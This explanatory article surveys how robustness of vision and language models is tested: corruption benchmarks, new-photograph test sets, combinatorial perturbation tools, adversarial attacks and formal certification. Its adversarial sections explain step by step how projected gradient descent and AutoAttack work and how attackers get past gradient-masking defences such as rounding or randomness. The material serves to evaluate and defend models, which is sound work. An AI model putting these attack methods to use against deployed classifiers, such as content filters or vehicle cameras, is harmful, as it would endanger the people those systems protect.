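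One large model labelled 99.8% of the clean images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the stickered images. Further training on the same distortions raised its accuracy to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickered images, so the distorted images still held enough information to identify the object. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics and far outperformed everyone on stickered images.

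Whether a model's familiarity with a corruption spoils a test depends on the test's purpose. If a tester wants to know whether a car's camera model works in fog, it doesn't matter that the model learned from foggy pictures, and testing it on a mosaic of other photographs is irrelevant. If the tester wants to know how the model will handle a change nobody anticipated, its performance on a corruption it has seen many times is poor evidence. Li and colleagues' finding that ImageNet-C has become too easy also comes partly from a version with 16 broad categories, which is much easier than the original, which has 1,000.

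### Severity levels and actual difficulty

Severity levels are settings of the program that alters the images, and a higher level is not necessarily harder for a model. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used 42 corruptions at three severity levels each and seven changes that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, making 133 settings in total.

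On a benchmark of questions that mostly depend on the picture, glass blur at the lowest level reduced the accuracy of nine of the models by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Darkening the picture at the highest level reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points, although it changed the picture's appearance far more. Glass blur also reduced accuracy more at the lowest level than at the higher levels. A resampling change caused the largest loss, 33.9 points.

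Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models process an image. The models divide it into small square patches. Glass blur and resampling scramble detail inside the patches, while darkening leaves the spatial pattern intact. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, a tester who runs only the highest severity level to save time can miss the most damaging setting.

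The highest level can also be too strong to be informative. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses ImageNet-C images, leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

### New photographs, hospitals and cameras

Simulated corruptions alter existing images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, instead collected 10,000 new photographs for a test set called ImageNetV2. They tried to keep everything else the same, so they used photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions.

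Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. A model's new accuracy was roughly

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier ones did, as the slope of 1.11 indicates. This counts against the explanation that developers, who had compared models on the original images for years, had gradually tuned their models to those images, because later models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates. Small differences in how workers select photographs can therefore shift accuracy by more than ten points. The gap has since narrowed, but DINOv3 still scores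 lower on ImageNetV2 (81.4%) than on the original images (88.4%).

ObjectNet changes the images more, showing everyday objects in varied scenes, with backgrounds and viewpoints that are uncommon in ImageNet. Of its categories, 113 overlap with ImageNet's. A model that has learned to associate chairs with an upright position and a dining room may fail to recognize a chair lying on a bed.

WILDS, a collection of datasets from several fields, applies the same idea to practical tasks. With its Camelyon17 dataset, testers train a model to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals, then measure its accuracy on slides from a hospital it has not seen. With its iWildCam dataset, they test a model on photos from wildlife cameras at new locations. These tests address a question a buyer would ask, whether the model will work at a new site.

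Strong results on everyday photographs don't guarantee strong results on medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), whose tests include tumour detection on Camelyon17, found that DINOv3 performed significantly worse on pathology slides than models built for such slides.

### From simulated to natural shifts

Because simulated tests are so much cheaper, it would be convenient if a model that improved on them also improved on naturally collected data. To find out, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a more accurate model usually does better on every test set. They defined effective robustness as

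ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. β is the accuracy on the shifted set expected from acc₁, based on a curve fitted to ordinary models. For example, if models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the first and 71% on the second has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

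Most techniques for making models robust gave them almost no effective robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to simulated changes at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. A model's standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2, so other properties could explain little of the variation between models.

Models trained to resist adversarial inputs were a partial exception. On sets of neighbouring video frames, where the score depends on the worst frame in each set, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. However, the training reduced their general accuracy. On the first dataset, the ResNet-50 models scored on average 8.5 points lower than a ResNet-50 without this training.

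Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, but one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

Models trained on far more data have since become common. The table lists the nine for which *DINOv3* reports ImageNet-C scores, in order of score. Each is a large model whose output goes to a simple classifier trained on ImageNet.

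| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 | 79.5% | 69.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
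| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 79.3% | 71.9% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 | 75.3% | 54.5% |

The same two models lead on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, and the same model comes last on both. The six in between rank in nearly opposite orders on the two benchmarks. DINOv2 handles corruptions better than SigLIP 2 but is 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet. Results from nine models that differ in size and training data can't establish a general rule, but they give no reason to treat a corruption score as a substitute for testing on new photographs.

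Simulation has a similar weakness in robotics. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, added patches of noise to the camera images of a small wheeled robot, first in a simulator and then on the real robot. The real robot failed in 95% of the cases where the simulator predicted failure, but the simulator predicted only 67% of the real robot's failures. A search program had placed the patches where they would disturb the steering most, so the figures may differ for rain or glare.

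### Several changes at once

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, whereas a car may encounter fog, low light and motion blur together. The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, TestifAI, that tests the simpler combinations and predicts the results for the rest.

Take three changes, contrast, scale and blur, each at one of six levels from 0 (no change) to 5. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible tests:

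| Changes applied | Number of tests | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| One | 15 | 3 changes × 5 levels |
| Two | 75 | 3 pairs × 5 × 5 levels |
| Three | 125 | 5 × 5 × 5 levels |

Each test applies one combination of changes to a whole set of labelled inputs and records the share that the model gets right. The number of tests given here assumes that the order of the changes doesn't matter. If blurring before brightening gives a different result from brightening before blurring, there are 916 tests.

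If the changes acted independently, testers could calculate the model's score on combinations of them without running those combinations. Suppose the model scores 0.9 with only the contrast changed, 0.8 with only the scale changed and 0.7 with only blur. The predicted score for all three together would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Testers can check the independence assumption by running the pairs. Contrast and scale together should score about 0.72, and a chi-squared test can determine whether the measured scores for the pairs differ too much from the predictions.

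The multiplication works only for a model that is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs. If a model scores 0.9 on clean images and three changes leave that score unaffected, multiplying the three single scores gives 0.729, although the true score for the combination is 0.9. Dividing each single score by the clean score, then multiplying the results together and by the clean score once, corrects the error. With a clean score of 0.95, the prediction in the earlier example rises from 0.504 to about 0.56.

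In practice, changes often interact, so TestifAI learns the pattern from data instead of relying on the product. It works in four steps:

1. The tester chooses the changes and their levels.
2. The tool runs the unaltered test, the 15 single changes and the 75 pairs. For every input, it records the combination of levels and whether the model was right.
3. It trains a random forest on these records. A random forest is a set of decision trees, here 100, that each ask questions such as "is blur above level 2?" and end in an estimated chance of a correct answer. The forest averages their estimates.
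4. The forest predicts the scores of the 125 triples. The tester can then ask for the average over any region, such as all tests with blur above 2 and brightness at 5.

Arif and colleagues compared the predictions with full runs on five tasks: handwritten digits, small colour pictures, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions. They report an overall error below 7%. When all three changes were applied at level 3 or higher, the error reached 10.9 percentage points.

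The forest is inherently limited in this harsh region because it predicts by averaging the scores it was trained on. It can't predict a score for a triple below the lowest score measured for the singles and pairs. If three strong changes together do more damage than any two, the forest will overestimate the model's robustness. Its average error over all 216 tests can still be low, because it was trained on 91 of them.

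Skipping the triples saves 58% of the model runs. TestifAI also processes inputs in batches of 100 and stops a test once the results settle. This raised the saving to between about 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but added nothing on the question pairs, so the headline range of 60 to 80% is approximate. With four changes, the method needs 171 of 1,296 combinations, or 13%.

The method assumes that testing changes singly and in pairs reveals most of what happens when more are combined. Adding a modest number of measured triples improved its predictions, and the harshest triples seem the best ones to add, given how the forest works. The method also requires changes that come in meaningful levels, and the tester has to judge whether a combination could occur in use and leaves the object recognizable. Arif and colleagues tried to exclude unrealistic combinations with an automatic measure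 of image quality, but images with the same score could be easy or impossible for a person to identify.

### Searching for damaging combinations

TestifAI estimates a score for every combination. A tester with little time may want only the most informative failures, in which the model does badly even though the altered inputs still resemble the originals. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for these failures.

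TESTNAV gives each combination two scores: how much it reduces performance and how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals. Suppose combination A lowers accuracy by 30 points at a similarity of 0.9, and B lowers it by 20 points at 0.8. A is better on both scores, so B is not worth inspecting. Combination C lowers accuracy by 50 points at a similarity of 0.6. It does more damage than A but alters the inputs more, so neither beats the other. The combinations that no other beats form the Pareto front, and TESTNAV searches for all of them.

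The search starts with 110 random combinations and keeps the best, favouring ones that differ from each other. It then creates new candidates by mixing the levels of two survivors and changing some at random, and repeats the process. Arif and colleagues established the right answer for each of four tasks by running all 1,296 combinations of four changes.

TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches that also found all of it. It still ran between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, so the saving was sometimes small. The study also compared how early each search found the front, using two similarity measures for each of four tasks. TESTNAV ranked first in three of these eight comparisons, including both for images, and simpler searches ranked first in the other five, all on text or code. TESTNAV may also have had an advantage because its settings came from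 5,120 trial runs on the same four tasks.

The result depends on how the tester measures similarity. For images, one measure compared each altered picture with its original, and 21 of the 27 combinations on the front involved only one or two changes. The other measure compared the altered set as a whole with the original set, and only 11 of the 27 combinations on that front involved one or two changes.

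### Rewording, formatting and spelling

For language models, natural variation includes typing errors, odd spacing and different ways of asking the same thing. Testers can run invariance tests on several versions of the same prompt.

A strict test of robustness to rewording counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every wording. Average accuracy for each wording doesn't show whether the model gets the same questions right each time. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly under each of five wordings would score 80% on the strict test if it got the same questions right every time, but 0% if it got a different fifth of them wrong under each wording.

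The TESTNAV study covers all three kinds of variation. For pairs of questions, it swapped in synonyms, added typing errors, changed contractions and altered punctuation, with one to five edits of each kind. The model, RoBERTa, judged 91.2% of 1,000 unaltered pairs correctly. For programming tasks, the study altered the prompts given to CodeGen-2B, a small model from 2022, by adding typing errors with a probability of 5% to 25%, changing the case of letters, adding and deleting spaces, and inserting one to five blank lines. With unaltered prompts, the model solved 23.2% of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and 31.9% of the 974 tasks in MBPP, another set.

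When similarity was measured by shared runs of characters, 15 of the 20 combinations on HumanEval's Pareto front involved three or four kinds of edit, as did 18 of the 24 on MBPP's. Testing typing errors, spacing and letter case only separately would have missed most of these combinations. For the question pairs, only 4 of 13 combinations involved three or four kinds of edit.

HumanEval's figure fell to 5 of 17 under a different similarity measure, which uses a language model to compare meaning. How much it matters to test edits together therefore depends partly on what a tester counts as a faithful rewrite. The models tested were also small and old, and a stray space may affect current ones less.

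### Average, worst-severity and relative-drop scores

Which model looks better can depend on how the test results are combined into a score. The table gives invented accuracies for two models under one corruption.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average of levels 1–5 | Worst level | Average drop from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 92% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 44% | 78% | 44% | 18 points |
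| Model B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 75% | 71% | 76% | 71% | 4 points |

Model A has higher average accuracy, while Model B has higher accuracy at its worst level and a smaller drop from clean accuracy. The drop is the least useful of these measures for choosing between the two, because B's small drop is partly due to its low clean accuracy. A is more accurate at every level up to 4.

Averaging over the levels treats them as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions and all five levels the same weight. A tester who knows the conditions of use can instead weight each level by how often it occurs. If levels 1 to 4 are equally common, Model A makes fewer errors overall as long as less than about a quarter of the images are at level 5. But errors at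 the worst level may matter more than the total if a mistake in the thickest fog could kill someone.

Real models can also rank differently depending on the measure. Saxena and colleagues calculated mCE, where lower is better, using another model instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Molmo2-8B scored 78.2 and InternVL3.5-4B scored 98.3, so Molmo2-8B was more robust by this measure. But its largest drop across the 133 settings was 33.9 points, compared with 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. Even the largest drop covers only a fixed list of changes, and an attacker searching for weaknesses could do more damage. These scores also don't measure whether a corruption hurts some groups of people more than others.

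Saxena and colleagues also divide each drop by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the picture. On a harder set of questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean pictures and about 24% with none. Its average accuracy rose slightly when the pictures were corrupted, which gave it the best relative score of the nine models. It had little accuracy to lose from corruption because it got most of its right answers without the pictures.

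## How is robustness to adversarial inputs tested?

An adversarial test starts with an input that the model gets right and searches for an allowed change that makes the model fail. A corruption benchmark tests every model on the same fogged or blurred images, whereas an attack uses the model under test to work out the most damaging change for each image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard for such tests, lists an ordinary classifier of small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) that labels 94.78% of clean images and 73.46% of corrupted ones correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, the classifier labels none correctly.

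### Threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make to the input. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Testers often assume white-box access even for a secret model, because weights can leak and adversarial images built on one model often fool a similar one.

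Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the allowed changes to an image x as a set:

S(x) = all valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the limit. Most tests use either the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

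A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 values, which testers scale to between 0 and 1. The usual maximum-norm limit is 8/255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual Euclidean limit is 0.5, which allows some changes that the maximum-norm limit rules out, and vice versa. Under the Euclidean limit, an attacker could change a single value by half its range or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each.

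### Robust accuracy

For m test images with correct labels y, the robust accuracy of a model f is

(1/m) · Σ min 1[f(z) = y], with the minimum over every z in S(x)

The term 1[f(z) = y] is 1 if the model labels z correctly and 0 otherwise. A single mislabeled version of an image makes the minimum 0, so an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model labels every allowed version correctly. The original image is one of those versions, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

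Testers cannot try every altered version of an image. If each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, it has up to 17 possible settings, so one small image has about 10^3,780 versions. Testers therefore run attacks and report the share of images for which every attack failed. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

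### Why random noise is no substitute

Adding random noise would be a much simpler test than searching. To see why it falls short, take a model that multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who wants to lower the total reduces every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. All the changes then push in the same direction:

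3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

Suppose a picture of a cat has a total of 0.1. Random changes of 8/255 would flip the label about once in 200 million tries, but an attacker could flip it by changing each value by less than 1/255. The attacker's change is 55 times as effective as the random one in this example, and would be 388 times as effective for a typical ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave roughly linearly over very small changes.

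### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights in this example. It gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each pixel value. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so the loss rises as p falls.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard white-box attack after Madry and colleagues used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). With a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, it works like this:

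1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the allowed set.
2. Run the model and calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times. If the model mislabels the image at any point, the attack has succeeded.

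In symbols, each round computes

x_new = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x)))

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, η the step size and P the projection. A pixel value that starts at 100 out of 255, and whose increase always raises the loss, goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and stays there. (The loss goes up, so "descent" is a misnomer.)

The attack recalculates the gradient at each step because the most damaging direction changes as the image changes. An older attack takes a single step of size ε, which is fast but can miss many adversarial inputs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained networks against one-step attacks at 8/255. The networks correctly labelled 84.89% of clean CIFAR-10 images on average, but 0% under stronger attacks.

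Madry and colleagues also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training. This method uses the attack to alter each training image, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered image. Most of the models that do well in the tests below were trained this way, which somewhat lowers their accuracy on unaltered images.

### When an attack fails

An attack may fail only because its search was badly tuned. Croce and Hein found that PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, and that the loss often stops rising after a few rounds, so a large number of rounds doesn't show that an attack is strong. In the study of one-step training, another network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 rounds of PGD but only 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks.

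The search can also fail because the model's gradients are useless, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein explain how the scale of the model's outputs alone can cause it. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the raw scores are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Multiplying all the raw scores by 100 does not change the label of any image, but the gap between the scores becomes 200 and the probability of "dog" falls to about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the model looks robust although it is no more robust than before.

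The design of some defences causes gradient masking, whether or not their developers realize it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defence can include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs from run to run. Or it can feed the network's output back into it many times, which makes the gradient explode or vanish.

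In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference that were meant to withstand white-box attacks but had no proof that they did. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers developed ways around each type of masking. If a defence rounds pixel values, for example, the attacker can skip the rounding when calculating the gradient and restore it when checking the label. If a defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

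Attacks designed for a particular defence, called adaptive attacks, take skill and time, so testers would like to know when masking is present. One warning sign, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a list of five such signs, which researchers had come to treat as a sufficient test, does not cover every case of masking, so a defence with none of the signs may still have masked weaknesses.

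### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that it doesn't need tuning for each new defence. It runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

| Attack | Information used | Search method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradients | Raises the cross-entropy loss | 100 rounds |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Gradients | Pushes towards nine wrong labels in turn, with a different loss | 9 × 100 rounds |
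| Targeted FAB | Gradients | Looks for the smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 rounds |
| Square Attack | Output scores only | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image found so far.

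The second attack uses a loss that rescaling cannot defeat. In its basic form, this loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3)

where z_y is the raw score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Square Attack covers the case in which the gradients are useless altogether.

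Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They describe it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence but does not provide adaptive attacks.

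AutoAttack may be close to the best available attack on ordinary adversarially trained models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) developed BETA, an attack based on different principles, and its results on CIFAR-10 matched AutoAttack's.

### RobustBench and the leading scores

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, produce output without randomness, and don't run an optimization procedure each time they label an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules make a standard attack more trustworthy, but as a result the leaderboard provides little information about randomized defences.

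Researchers can submit results from stronger attacks, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The table shows the leading model for each test, with an ordinary model for comparison where the leaderboard has one.

| Images and limit | Leading model: clean accuracy | Leading model: robust accuracy | Ordinary model: clean accuracy | Ordinary model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
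| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), maximum norm 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | – | – |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0% |

Progress on these tests has slowed or moved elsewhere. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same CIFAR-10 model first. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on that test, so accuracy rose by about 30 points in six years. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images when an attacker makes changes that people would barely notice.

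Adaptive attacks are still needed because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. But it contains an extra operation that interferes with gradients, and its accuracy fell to 73.10% when attackers replaced that operation with a smoother one in the gradient calculation. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and therefore calls this model the most robust.

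Other corrections on the RobustBench leaderboard are larger. One model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried adversarial images made for the model it was based on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after testers restarted Square Attack 30 times and added a gradient attack. A gap of one or two percentage points between defences of different designs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

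### Proving that no attack exists

Certification aims to prove that no failure exists, rather than searching for one. A program called a verifier takes the network, an image and a limit on how much the image may change, and tries to prove that no change within that limit alters the predicted label.

The basic method is bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each neuron can take. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden neurons:

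h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "cat" if s is positive. For these inputs, h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.3. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.05. Then x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. This means h₁ is at least 0.90 and h₂ is at most 0.30, so s is at least 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.5 = 0.10. Because s stays positive, no allowed change can alter the output.

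If the limit is 0.1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails. Yet the network is robust at this limit too. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.7, and x₁ cannot be both. Better verifiers avoid this by passing formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Neither neuron's sum can drop below zero here, so

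s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5

Since x₂ is at least 0.3, s is at least 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

At a limit of 0.12, x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so h₂ may be zero and the formula no longer holds everywhere. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the formula still applies and s is at least 0.06. If x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and s is at least 0.46. Since s is positive in both cases, the answer is safe.

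This splitting is called branch and bound. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion. Verifiers try to settle most cases early with good bounds, but they often run out of time on large networks.

### The verification competition

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that eleven teams entered. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams the year before. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

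The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck came a close second with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code.

The problems ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But a network's size doesn't reliably show what a verifier can prove about it, since some of the properties for the large classifier let the attacker change only a single pixel. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of problems for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These transformers had two or three layers, and the problems used a limit of 1/255.

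Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. One set of competition problems used networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 2/255, one of these networks had a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%, from a network with a clean accuracy of 57.19%. The RobustBench leader's 73.71% is more than twice as high as that certified accuracy, but it counts correctly labelled images on which the attacks failed, without requiring proof that no allowed change would alter the label.

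A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified score, which is a lower bound, and its score under attack, which is an upper bound. RobustBench includes a small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The gap is far wider for the leading models, because no verifier has proved a comparable lower bound for them.

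Bugs in verification software can also make its proofs wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the competition's fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with 955 from an unfinished newcomer and one from the winner. The competition includes some problems with known answers to help expose such bugs, and the organizers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also calculate with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so the network can give an input very close to the boundary between two labels a different label from the one the verifier calculated.

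### Randomized smoothing

Unlike bound propagation, which has to follow every calculation in the network, randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size. The tester makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common label as the answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the network on its own.

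It works because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one, so a label that won by a large margin must still win. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and p is a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. Φ⁻¹(p) converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.58. For p = 0.9 and the same σ, the radius is 0.32.

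A radius of 0.58 covers the usual Euclidean limit for CIFAR-10 but not the usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the object, so the network makes more mistakes.

The tester has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.99993, which limits the radius at σ = 0.25 to roughly 0.95. Running the network 100,000 times for one image also takes a lot of computation.

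### Between the average and the worst case

Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that a random change within the limit leaves the model's output the same. This measure lies between average accuracy and the worst case. Suppose a model labels three images correctly. No allowed change makes it mislabel the first image, but one in a million random changes makes it mislabel the second, and 5% make it mislabel the third. Its average accuracy under random changes is 98.3%. If the tester tolerates a failure rate of up to 1% per image, the first two images pass, but only the first passes the worst-case test.

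An average accuracy of 99% could mean that every image fails under 1% of changes, or that 1% of the images fail under all of them. Limiting the failure rate allowed for each image distinguishes these cases. As that limit approaches zero, the probabilistic test approaches the worst-case test.

A tester can estimate the failure rate by sampling random changes to an image, without using gradients. If none of n random changes causes an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 samples per image, while showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

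The result of a test with random changes depends on the kind of changes the tester chooses. Independent noise in each pixel may be a fair model of the noise from a cheap camera sensor, but it doesn't resemble the effects of rain or a scratched lens.

### Are small-norm attacks realistic?

Critics often object that real attackers have no reason to keep each pixel change within 8/255. To get a banned picture past a filter, an attacker can crop it, rotate it or paste text over it. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera usually cannot edit the image and has to alter the scene instead.

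These tests measure a model's worst-case performance within a precise limit on how much an image can change, and do not predict what attackers will do. Changes this small almost never alter what a picture shows, so nearly every failure is a real error. Many other test generators have trouble with invalid images, which the limit avoids. A failure also counts under looser threat models, since an attacker with more freedom can still make the same small change.

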